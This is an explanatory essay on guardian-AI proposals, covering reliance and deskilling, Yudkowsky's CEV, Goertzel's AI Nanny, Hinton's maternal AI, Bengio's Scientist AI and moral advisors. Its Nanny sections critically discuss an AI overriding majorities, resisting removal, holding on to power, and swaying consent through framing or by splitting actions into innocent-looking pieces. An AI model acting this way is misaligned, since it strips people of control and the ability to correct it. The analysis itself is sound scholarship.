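# AI as a guardian of human judgement: the proposals and the risks of dependence

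## What is a guardian AI, and when is human judgement intact?

A guardian AI is an artificial intelligence system that would protect a person, a group or all of humanity from bad decisions. People have proposed such machines since at least the 1960s, and the proposals have little in common beyond that purpose. They range from a machine that controls dangerous technologies on everyone's behalf to a plug-in that highlights a rude sentence. A related idea is the developmental aid, an AI that would make its users better at reasoning, so that they need it less. With either kind of system, people who rely on it for their decisions may lose the ability to make them, follow the machine when it is wrong, or gradually come to pursue aims that somebody else chose for them.

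Protecting someone is different from improving her abilities. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which helps a person get the right answer to a hard multiplication but leaves her no better at arithmetic because it does the multiplying for her.

The proposals differ in what the AI does (decide, warn, advise, question or teach), whom it serves and whether it ever withdraws. The AI Nanny, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is a somewhat superhuman AI that would decide for humanity, controlling dangerous technology for a limited period and then giving up control. An artificial moral advisor would recommend the action that best fits a person's own stated principles, and the proposal doesn't require it ever to stop. A Socratic assistant would question a person's moral reasoning and leave the conclusion to them. A guardian angel would protect one user's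 decisions, either by warning the user or by imitating the user's values and acting for them. Other tools serve a group, for instance by helping people who disagree to find a position they can share. Withdrawal also takes different forms, since the AI Nanny would hand back power, while a good tutor withdraws because the pupil no longer needs hints.

Businesses use the similar term "guardian agents" for products that monitor other AI systems, whereas a guardian AI protects people from their own bad decisions. Guardian agents review the output of other AI systems, track their actions and block any that break a company's rules. The market research firm Gartner (2025) predicts that by 2030 these products will make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own.

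### One angry email, five responses

Suppose Ines has drafted an email late at night to a colleague who presented her work as his own. The draft calls him a thief and copies in forty people, and she is about to send it.

An AI that decides for Ines holds her message until nine the next morning or sends a calmer version. An AI that warns her shows a banner pointing out the accusation and the forty recipients, but she can still press send. An AI that advises her considers what she has said she cares about (credit for the work, and being able to share an office with this man) and recommends a short private note now and a talk with her manager tomorrow. An AI that questions her asks only, "What do you want him to do after reading this?" and doesn't suggest an answer. An AI that teaches her works with her over weeks. She goes through her old drafts, marks the sentences she came to regret, and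 practises until she can spot such sentences without a prompt.

*Design Sketches* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, proposes nearly this product. Its "heated-email guard" would flag the tone of a message and suggest a cooling-off period, a rewrite or a second opinion. The note also describes a more general guardian angel that would match its response to the severity of the problem. Its responses would range from doing nothing, through a faint visual cue or a gentle question, to an explicit warning with analysis and, optionally, an alert to a trusted outsider. Because one product can warn on one occasion and ask a question on another, the five categories describe what an AI does on a given occasion better than they describe whole products.

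They also conflict. The overnight hold protects Ines most but gives her the least practice, since she avoids the damage without judging anything. The question makes her judge for herself, but she may answer it badly and send the email anyway.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Ines's autonomy partly determines whether any of these responses wrongs her. Autonomy here means her ability to form aims and make decisions that she would still endorse if she knew what had shaped them. Philosophers dispute the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements into two groups. Competency conditions cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own, commonly because she can reflect on them and stand by them.

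Standing by a desire doesn't prove that a person's judgement is intact. If someone has manipulated Ines for years, the manipulation may also have distorted the judgement she uses to approve of her desires. Adding another layer of approval doesn't solve the problem, because the manipulation may have distorted that too. One solution is to look at how she came to have her desires, which is why the definition above includes the words "if she knew what had shaped them".

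People who freely hand over their choices are a harder case. Suppose Ines decides, calmly and with good information, to let an AI run her correspondence, her diary and her savings. She remains autonomous on a procedural account of autonomy, because she reached the decision by a sound process, but not on a substantive account, because she now lives under outside direction, however freely she chose it. Critics object that the substantive account lets a theorist dismiss any way of life that involves obedience, and it does seem to imply that nuns and soldiers lack autonomy too. The definition used here follows the procedural account, so heavy reliance on an AI does not by itself count as a loss of autonomy.

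Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. The overnight hold meets all three if Ines's employer switched it on for her benefit without asking her. If she set it up herself while calm, she has consented, so the same hold is not paternalistic. If the employer holds the email to avoid a lawsuit, the hold still interferes with her choice, but it is not paternalistic because the reason for it is not her own good.

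A warning is milder than the all-night hold. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts warnings and reminders as "nudges", which change how people encounter a choice without removing any option. With the economist Richard Thaler, he defends nudging as "libertarian paternalism", which leaves people free to choose and aims at their good as they see it. Soft paternalism falls between the warning and the all-night hold. It permits interference only for long enough to establish that a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. John Stuart Mill's example was a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft version of the email guard would stop the message, check that Ines had noticed the forty recipients, and then let her send it.

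Whether an intervention targets means or ends also matters. A weakly paternalistic guardian would stop the email because Ines would lose the credit she wants, while a strongly paternalistic one would stop it because its designers value a quiet career above speaking one's mind. Forethought concedes that people could see guardian angels as overly paternalistic and suggests presenting them as a way of catching silly mistakes, but someone would still have to decide which mistakes are silly.

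### Offloading, reliance and lost skill

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, for example by writing an appointment in a diary. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which such strategies cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. *Outsourcing cognition* separates assistive offloading, where a reminder supports a person's own thinking, from substitutive offloading, where the technology replaces it. The banner on Ines's screen is close to a reminder, while the automatic rewrite is substitutive.

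Reliance means acting on an AI's output. Over-reliance means accepting that output when it is wrong and the person could have rejected it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that this is a behaviour, not a feeling. They distinguish it from trust because the wish to save time or effort can also lead people to rely on a system. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole although she has the expertise to reject it. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance.

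Over-reliance occurs in individual decisions, whereas dependence is a pattern that builds up over months, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that each can occur without the other. A first-time user may accept a false answer, while a daily user of a very accurate system may never accept an error and still forget how to do the work. That forgetting is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have been practice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, in which a person learns a faulty method from faulty output. An experienced doctor who has lost a skill can refresh it, but a trainee who never learned to reason through a case has to start from nothing and may not realise what is missing.

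### Three tests of intact judgement

These ideas suggest three tests. They are working tests, put together here from separate fields, and no established scale combines them in this form.

- **Unaided skill** is how well a person performs without the AI. It corresponds to the competency side of autonomy.
- **Sound reliance** is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers usually call it appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.
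- **Ownership of aims** is whether the goals a person pursues remain her own. It corresponds to the authenticity side.

In principle, researchers can measure unaided skill simply by taking the AI away and setting the task. Measuring sound reliance takes more care. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares a person's answer before the AI's advice with her answer after it. Her reliance is sound if she keeps her right answer when the AI is wrong, and switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI is right.

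Merging these outcomes into one score can hide a failure. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave right advice in 75% of trials. Participants handled the advice correctly 61.8% of the time with a plain display and 66.9% with a richer one that broke the advice down and explained it. All of the gain came from agreeing with the AI more often. With the richer display, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The total rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Had the AI been wrong half the time, and had participants followed and overridden advice at the same rates, they would have handled it correctly 55.8% of the time with the plain display and 56.4% with the richer one.

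People can also fail by rejecting good advice from an AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of the chances the AI gave them to fix an error, and let it talk them out of a right answer 1.7% of the time. A test for gullibility alone would not have measured these teams' larger problem.

No similar count can show whether a person's aims are her own. An observer would have to know what she wanted before, what has influenced her since, and how she would react if she learned of that influence.

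A person can pass one test and fail another. A doctor may read scans well on her own but abandon a correct diagnosis when the software disagrees, so her skill is intact but her reliance on the software is unsound. A lawyer who has let an AI draft contracts for years may struggle to write one from scratch, yet still catch a clause that would seriously harm his client. He may not keep that ability, because spotting a bad clause takes much of the same knowledge as writing a good one. A student may write well unaided and notice every mistake his chatbot makes, yet over a year of conversations come to want a career that he would reject if he learned that the chatbot's maker was paid for each recruit.

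### Why dependence is not bad in itself

Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who wants to invest for his retirement but doesn't want to learn how. He leaves most of the decisions to an adviser he trusts, human or artificial, and spends his time on things he finds more rewarding. He would fail a test of unaided skill in investing, and perhaps also a test of whether he relies on his adviser soundly, but the aim is entirely his own. Erler and Müller see no reason to criticise him, and it is hard to find one.

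Older aids support that verdict. Socrates feared that writing would "implant forgetfulness" (quoted in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload*), yet hardly anyone would now give up writing to get the memory back. Calculators in schools caused similar alarm in the 1960s. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), those fears proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and moved the emphasis to higher-order reasoning. The same paper warns that the comparison with AI is imperfect, because AI is moving into judgement and interpretation. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the calculator was harmless because it is highly reliable, it replaces one narrow skill, and its errors usually do little harm. Language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) are not yet reliable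 across the fields where people use them, and they can displace writing and critical reasoning together. People whose critical reasoning has weakened are also less able to notice when the tool fails.

Doctors are a closer comparison, since they do offer judgement. Armitage and Redshaw (2024) observe in *Can you help me?* that people have outsourced their thinking to one another for untold generations. A patient cannot diagnose herself and can seldom check the diagnosis she gets, so her safety depends on safeguards such as licensing and second opinions. The rule of informed consent leaves the choice of treatment with her. Such support can even be part of what makes a person autonomous. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites the idea of a "scaffolding" for autonomy that includes technology as well as other people. The comparison fits moral choices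 less well. Erler and Müller argue that someone who always deferred to a moral adviser, and could only repeat its reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of herself.

Dependence is worrying because the help can fail, be withdrawn, or serve someone else. Failures already happen. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that a language model had invented six of its citations. Sound reliance is the defence against such failures. Withdrawal is a greater threat with an AI service, which a company can reprice, alter or shut down, than with a calculator, which its owner keeps. Users who lose the service have only their unaided skill to rely on.

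When an AI's help serves someone else's interests, users risk pursuing aims that are not their own. Erler and Müller consider an adviser whose maker has programmed it to steer users in ways that serve the company or its partners, and Forethought calls tools like its own "fallen angels" when they constrain or manipulate people's choices. Users will find this danger the hardest to notice, because advice that favours another party can be accurate nearly all the time, without the errors of failed help or the gap left when help is withdrawn.

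## Could an AI watch over humanity while it matures?

The most ambitious guardian AIs would protect all of humanity, so nobody could opt out of them. The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill described an early version in his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* treats the book as a forecast of cloud computing, but Parkhill also thought shared computers could help keep the peace. The United States was then connecting its military command systems to the information systems of agencies such as the CIA. Parkhill guessed that the Soviet Union might be building something similar, and he imagined that "in some future more rational world" the two systems could become one network under the United Nations. The network would help police arms-control agreements and direct peacekeeping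 troops.

Parkhill's machine would have served an institution that people still ran, and he expected the world to become more rational before anyone connected it. Later proposals would introduce the machine before then, on the grounds that people are not yet wise enough to do without it.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

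Coherent extrapolated volition applies this reasoning to everyone. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in one another's company. It would then act where those wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who share them, so a strong, clear wish among 10% of people might block a weak and muddled one among 60%. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

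Yudkowsky wanted the AI to heed a "no" more readily than a "yes". Suppose people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. Later in the same essay, he demoted this rule and others about how much agreement the AI needs from the core of the design, because they might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

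The plan explicitly allows the AI to override people's decisions. Yudkowsky says people shouldn't treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should leave it there, because people predict each other badly and enjoy meddling. He exempts the AI because a genie that warns Fred and then grants him a fatal wish has hardly helped him. The case for this exemption depends on how accurate the AI's predictions are, and people could check only some of them. Fred can look inside box B, but he can't check a prediction about a wish he would form only after decades of growth. Yudkowsky accepts that people would find some of the extrapolated wishes attributed to them incomprehensible.

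### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) thought plans of this kind were far beyond current science and looked for something that engineers could build sooner. His AI Nanny would give people time to work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the upheaval he expects when AI far beyond human intelligence arrives. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in physical space. It would also command a huge force of robots and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. Goertzel calls it "mildly superhuman", but he also suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes.

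The Nanny would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve a set of built-in goals:

- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods such as food and housing
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
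- stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals
- avoid changing these goals
- avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly.

Goertzel chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. The comparison is slightly off, since his Nanny would hand control to another AI, not to the grown-up children. He presents the list as a rough sketch and doesn't much like the idea himself. He thinks the Nanny, like government, is offensive but something people need.

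### Testing the five premises

Goertzel begins by arguing that nobody can practically halt the advance of technology. If the United States stopped work on AI, he says, China and Russia would see an opportunity. His critics accept a similar claim. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agree that humanity is unlikely to stop voluntarily.

But "unlikely" is weaker than "impracticable", and the difference matters because installing the Nanny would also take unprecedented cooperation between governments, unless one party imposed it on the rest. Governments that could agree on a Nanny could perhaps agree on restraint instead. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) note in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that the world had only around 200chip factories, and that closing them would cut off the supply of new computers, although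 the existing ones might already be enough to build advanced AI. Goertzel answers that governments could not enforce selective bans without a Nanny to help them. That is a better argument than the premise, because it gives a reason why an agreement to stop might not be enough even if people reached one.

Goertzel's next premise is that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill. He imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists. The trend is plausible, but he gives no figures for it and leaves out improvements in defence. Turchin and colleagues say that bioweapons are harder to develop and use than films suggest. Still, a single successful attack could be catastrophic, so his argument doesn't require such attacks to be easy or common.

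Goertzel also expects people to become less and less able to monitor all this technology. Yet to show that the Nanny is feasible, he cites as "rather compelling" the argument that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing, in which case people could do much of the watching themselves. He could reply that somebody has to interpret all those recordings and that people are too slow, but that is a reason to try weaker tools first. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of AI Nanny. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a data-driven system built by a large international project, and the third is a police force of narrow AIs, each limited to one kind of task. Only the fourth is as intelligent as Goertzel's version.

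The most disputed premise is that a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could safely launch the Singularity. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, rejected it. They argued, in Turchin and colleagues' summary, that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it repeatedly rewrites itself, which the Nanny wouldn't do.

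That reply solves only one of several problems. In a comment on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong forum post about Goertzel's essay, the user jimrandomh agrees that capping an AI's intelligence is probably a good safeguard, at least for a short testing period. But he argues that a capped AI with full control over the world poses most of the same dangers. Its goals could drift even if its code didn't change, because the world would change and so would the definitions the AI uses to understand it.

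Goertzel is probably right that, other things being equal, an AI that never redesigns itself would be easier to make safe than one that does. But by his own account, nobody knows how to make the self-redesigning kind safe, so the easier task could still be far too hard. He also concedes that building in the goals might be a more serious problem if designers poorly understood the AI's internal workings. He expected the first advanced AIs to have explicitly stated goals. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn their behaviour in training, and developers can't simply write seven goals into one and be sure that it has adopted them.

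The last premise is the value judgement that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable, which is why the Nanny has to be temporary. However, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a Nanny designed to hold off the Singularity forever, and two centuries is already a very long restriction by most people's standards. Goertzel admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary. If researchers found a safe design after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180. He replies that they would be having a pretty good time and that patience is a virtue.

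Even if all five premises are true, they don't establish that anyone should build the Nanny. For that, the Nanny must also be less likely to cause a catastrophe than the alternatives. Goertzel relies on this comparison when he answers his critics, but he doesn't estimate the risk of either the Nanny or the alternatives.

### When its goals conflict

Suppose a company invents a kitchen appliance that makes medicines from downloaded recipes. It would cure many diseases cheaply, and 85% of people want it on sale. The Nanny calculates that somebody could also use it to make a virus deadly enough to bring down the power grids and factories the Nanny depends on. Should the Nanny ban the appliance?

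The Nanny's duty to prevent threatening technologies favours banning the appliance, but its inhibition against doing what a strong majority opposes counts against a ban. The duty to end disease points both ways, since the appliance cures some diseases and might create a worse one. A doctor could tell the Nanny that it has misunderstood the word "threaten", but it only has to be open to her suggestion, and need not accept it. Goertzel's list doesn't rank or weight the goals, so two teams could follow it faithfully and build Nannies that reach opposite decisions.

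Ranking the majority's wishes and the duty to prevent threats would settle the matter, but either order has a drawback. If the majority always comes first, people can vote away their protection one popular invention at a time, even though the reason for having a Nanny was that they had trouble controlling dangerous inventions. If the duty to prevent threats always comes first, the majority loses its safeguard in the cases where it would want one. A compromise might let the Nanny overrule people only when the danger is extreme, but then the Nanny's own estimate of the danger would determine how much power it has.

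The majority safeguard is also vague, because the list doesn't specify how much the imagined majority knows. People who hear only that the Nanny will ban a medicine machine would object, while people who have studied its forecast of the virus might not. As jimrandomh points out, the Nanny could influence the answer by how it presents an action, or by splitting an objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces. He adds that most people might come to trust the Nanny so much that they wouldn't object to anything. The safeguard would then fail because people relied on the Nanny too much, even if it hadn't deceived anyone.

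### Who could install it, and who could correct it

Goertzel accepts that the Nanny would need something like a world government. Either the leading powers would cooperate more closely, or one party would install it without asking the others. He thinks cooperation will become easier once leaders see how serious the risks are. Turchin and colleagues doubt that a world government would appear peacefully under present conditions. They suggest that a disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecks infrastructure in many countries, might change this.

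Acting alone could cause the catastrophe that the Nanny is supposed to prevent. Turchin and colleagues warn that stopping the creation of a Chinese AI with an American one could count as an act of war. A rival that learned of such a plan might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

Goertzel answers the complaint that worldwide surveillance is too hard by saying that the technology is advancing quickly, but this addresses only the engineering question. When critics call the scheme odious, he agrees, and quotes Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. But democracy's great advantage is that voters can remove a bad government, and the Nanny's list contains no procedure for removing it early.

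The developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel suggests that fear would deter them, because rivals who suspected a hidden password might capture and torture them to get it. But that threat would do little to deter people who already command the world's robots and cameras. He also suggests developing the Nanny through an open, international and democratic process, which is more promising but brings back the need for cooperation.

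Goertzel admits that he has no perfect solution to the risk that the Nanny will misread its goals. It is supposed to listen to people who think it has misread them, but it could misread that instruction too. jimrandomh calls the instruction a security hole, because an AI that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones. He suggests letting only a small group of trustworthy thinkers correct it. Goertzel recommends learning how the Nanny behaves before giving it much power. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that people would be unable to undo the mistake if somebody discovered a fatal flaw soon after launch.

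Goertzel is more confident that the Nanny wouldn't cling to power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this argument is mainly evolutionary and so applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and he attributes the corrupting effect of power to human psychology. But the Nanny could hold on to power without becoming greedy, because it would have a duty to prevent threats to its work and more control would help it do that. As the 200 years ran out, the most threatening technology on Earth would be its own successor, which researchers would have to design and test while the Nanny was still in charge. Carl Shulman, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, suggests that the Nanny would probably prohibit only unauthorised or unsupervised research. That would make a handover possible, but the Nanny would be supervising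 work on its own replacement.

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin looks for a version that is easier to control because it is closer to a human being. One candidate is an upload, a computer copy of a human mind. Because that technology is lagging, Turchin considers a functional model of a human mind, or a group of people with narrow AI tools, more plausible. Such a Nanny might be easier to understand, but it would also have the human weakness for power that Goertzel's machine was supposed to lack.

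### Would people grow up, and who would decide that they had?

Goertzel hopes that two centuries of protected research will teach people far more about what is possible. Besides knowledge, maturity presumably includes handling dangerous things responsibly. A good nanny teaches this gradually, first holding a child's hand at the road, later watching from the kerb, and eventually letting the child cross alone. None of the AI Nanny's goals is to give people harder decisions as they improve. It would block the technologies it considered too threatening, so people would get little practice in governing them and might do badly on a test of unaided skill. Many of those alive at the handover would never have lived without it, although some older people might remember life before it if it had ended involuntary death. No society has lived under anything comparable, so this is a guess, with no direct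 evidence either way.

Yudkowsky leaves people more room to learn. He notes that one way to help Fred is to let him pick the wrong box so that he chooses more carefully next time. He also imagines that the AI might set a small number of background rules that people can understand, instead of managing the details of their lives. Power would also shift gradually. As people became wise enough for their actual decisions to match their volitions, they could decide what the AI does by voting directly.

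The two plans also time the handover differently. Goertzel schedules it after 200 years, so no one has to judge readiness, but it would happen whether or not anyone was ready. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. In the same LessWrong discussion, Richard Kennaway compares this with Britain's income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed every year since.

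In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would use its model of people to determine when they were ready, so somebody might need to check the model. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he isn't sure that people today should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had been shown the America of 2000, many would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who knows only the present may likewise reject real moral progress. Waiting to ask the people of the future wouldn't solve the problem, because by then the AI would have helped shape what they approve of.

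### A mother or a scientist

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has proposed a guardian that would protect people because it cares about them. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Fortune, 2025). Goertzel had dismissed a similar argument as mainly evolutionary. Hinton concludes that people can't expect to dominate a more intelligent AI. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he thinks developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him on what would happen otherwise: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

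He was still making the case in 2026. TechCentral.ie quotes him calling for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", arguing that people can fire an assistant but not their mother. The article's writer objects that the metaphor is sexist because it assumes care is feminine.

A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she responds to its needs. She doesn't take its instructions, and she would take away the medicine machine. Hinton counts it as an advantage that nobody could dismiss such an AI, but this is close to the central fear of the Nanny's critics. Fortune also quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies", which doesn't mention that babies grow up. Most real mothers want their children to become independent, so an AI that faithfully copied a mother's care might be a better guardian than the slogan suggests. But developers would still need a way to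 instil that motive and to tell whether they had succeeded.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, would rather build an AI that has no motives. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system could also act as a guardrail on AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

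The guardrail would protect people from other AI systems, which makes it closer to the commercial "guardian agents" than to a guardian AI. But a Scientist AI used as a forecaster could help people avoid their own mistakes. It would estimate how likely the medicine machine is to cause an epidemic, and people would decide whether to allow the machine. They would keep practising that kind of judgement, and the AI would hold no power that it later had to give up.

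For the same reason, it couldn't stop anyone from ignoring the forecast. Turchin and colleagues distinguish "local" solutions, which make one AI safe, from "global" ones, which also prevent dangerous AI elsewhere, and a Scientist AI is local unless governments require everyone to use it. They also cite an argument by the writer Gwern that tools which only answer questions are less efficient than agents that act. If that is right, developers will be tempted to turn a Scientist AI into an agent, and somebody would have to stop them. Goertzel wanted a Nanny to do that kind of enforcement.

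## How could an AI adviser improve a person's moral judgement?

An AI adviser would serve a single person, who could ignore its advice or stop using it. Philosophers usually discuss the idea as a form of moral enhancement, the use of technology to make people morally better. Many earlier proposals of this kind relied on drugs or brain stimulation, for instance to make people more trusting or less aggressive, whereas an adviser would not alter the user's biology.

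*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with the example of a person who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup, but picks the wrong bin because she doesn't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will end up. People can also go wrong when they have the relevant facts. Racist intuitions can distort the judgements of people who sincerely believe in equality, and people who know what they ought to do may be too weak-willed or irritable to do it. An AI could help with each of these problems, but the main proposals differ in how much of the judging they would leave to the user.

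Suppose Daniel's mother, Ruth, has dementia. She has just asked him when her husband will be home, as she does most evenings. Her husband died four years ago. When Daniel tells her so, she grieves as if hearing it for the first time. When he says that his father is working late, she settles down, but Daniel feels like a liar.

### A machine that decides

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) call a system that takes over people's moral decisions entirely "exhaustive enhancement". In the direct version, the machine directly controls people's behaviour, for example through a brain implant. In the indirect version, people could still disobey, but the machine or a political system would punish them for it. In the 1990s, the computer scientist James Gips saw the attraction of using machines to work out what is right, because they are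 impartial, consistent and free from fatigue. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went much further and argued that people should die out and leave the world to machines of this kind.

With such a machine, Daniel doesn't have to think about the question his mother, Ruth, has asked. He follows its instruction to say that his father is at work. His only real choice was to hand such decisions to the machine, and he may have made that choice years ago. If Ruth asks tomorrow why her husband never phones, Daniel will need another instruction from the machine.

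Lara and Deckers raise five objections:

- People don't agree on which moral theory the machine should follow.
- The machine could go wrong, through a programming error or a physical fault.
- Computers can't make moral judgements and can only imitate them.
- Obedience to the machine would end moral progress.
- Morality itself would die, because people would stop working out what is right.

People would disagree about moral theories however clever computers became. Lara and Deckers think that offering people a choice of machines would make matters worse. If Daniel obeys a machine built to put honesty first and his sister obeys one built to put happiness first, they can't reach agreement by talking, because neither is doing the reasoning. Designers can't simply copy what most people think, either. Researchers at MIT asked over two million people how a driverless car should choose between its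 possible victims, and found that the answers varied significantly between cultures.

The risk of faults doesn't depend on any permanent limit of computers either. Language models probably make it worse, because nobody can yet read everything a model has learned in training the way a programmer can read an older system's rules line by line.

Language models cast most doubt on the claim that computers can't make moral judgements. Lara and Deckers support it by distinguishing analytic statements, which are true by definition, from synthetic ones, which are not. "It is good to be consistent" is synthetic, because someone who rejects it makes no logical error. They argue that a computer can imitate synthetic judgements only by using parameters that somebody fixed in advance, so it can't respond properly to a morally new fact. Their example is Geoff, a lifelong mussel-eater who comes across creatures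 on an island that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. As he is about to boil them, they speak to him. Geoff might change his mind, but Lara and Deckers expect a computer to go on treating the creatures as mussels.

This describes a program that checks a list of features, whereas a language model learns from vast amounts of text and has no such list. A current chatbot that received Geoff's story would almost certainly treat the talking as important. Lara and Deckers could reply that the chatbot would still be imitating concern, since they think moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity. That question remains open, because a fitting answer doesn't prove that there is any feeling behind it. But the practical claim that a computer would miss the new fact now looks doubtful. Lara has also changed his own position, and in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021)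 he describes his later assistant as an artificial moral agent that would make ethical judgements about its user's answers, though without consciousness or free will.

The objection about moral progress depends partly on the same view of computers. Lara and Deckers think a machine that only simulates judgement would keep morality as it was when someone programmed the machine. A machine from the nineteenth century might still enforce that century's views on slavery and women. Language models are less rigid, since developers can retrain them and users can ask them to argue against prevailing opinion. But Lara and Deckers also follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that progress needs dissent, and there would be no dissent if everyone obeyed a machine, even a flexible one.

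The fear that morality would die doesn't depend on computers being limited. People who can't tell right from wrong can't check the machine's advice, so they would be following it on blind faith, while those who can may lose that ability if they stop using it. A better machine would increase this danger, because people would have fewer reasons to overrule it.

### Advice from the user's own principles

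The artificial moral advisor avoids much of this by starting from what the user already believes. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest several ways for her to enter those beliefs. She could state her principles directly, or choose a ready-made set, such as one that Catholic experts have prepared for people who want to be good Catholics but aren't sure what that requires. Someone with no worked-out moral theory could answer questions about particular situations, and the advisor would infer her rules from her answers. It would then collect the relevant facts, compare the options and recommend the one that best fits her principles, perhaps with a ranking of the others. When they wrote, a simple version already existed in the Humane Eating Project's app, which finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

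Giubilini and Savulescu adapted the design from a theory that the philosopher Roderick Firth published in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. On his account, such statements concern how an "ideal observer" would react, for example with approval. Critics objected that no human being could meet his description of this observer. Giubilini and Savulescu accept the objection and propose building a machine that comes closer than humans do.

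| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Looks only for facts that matter to the user's principles |
| Can picture and use all those facts at once | Handles far more information at once than a person can |
| Is disinterested | Keeps this feature, unless the user tells it to favour someone |
| Is dispassionate | Keeps this feature, though it may advise on which emotions are appropriate |
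| Is consistent | Keeps this feature: the same principles and facts produce the same advice |
| Is otherwise a normal person | Drops this feature, since the user is the normal person |

Firth was trying to explain morality, so he couldn't limit his observer to the morally relevant facts without assuming what he wanted to explain. The AI adviser has a practical purpose and has to stop gathering facts at some point, so it uses the person's principles to decide which facts are relevant.

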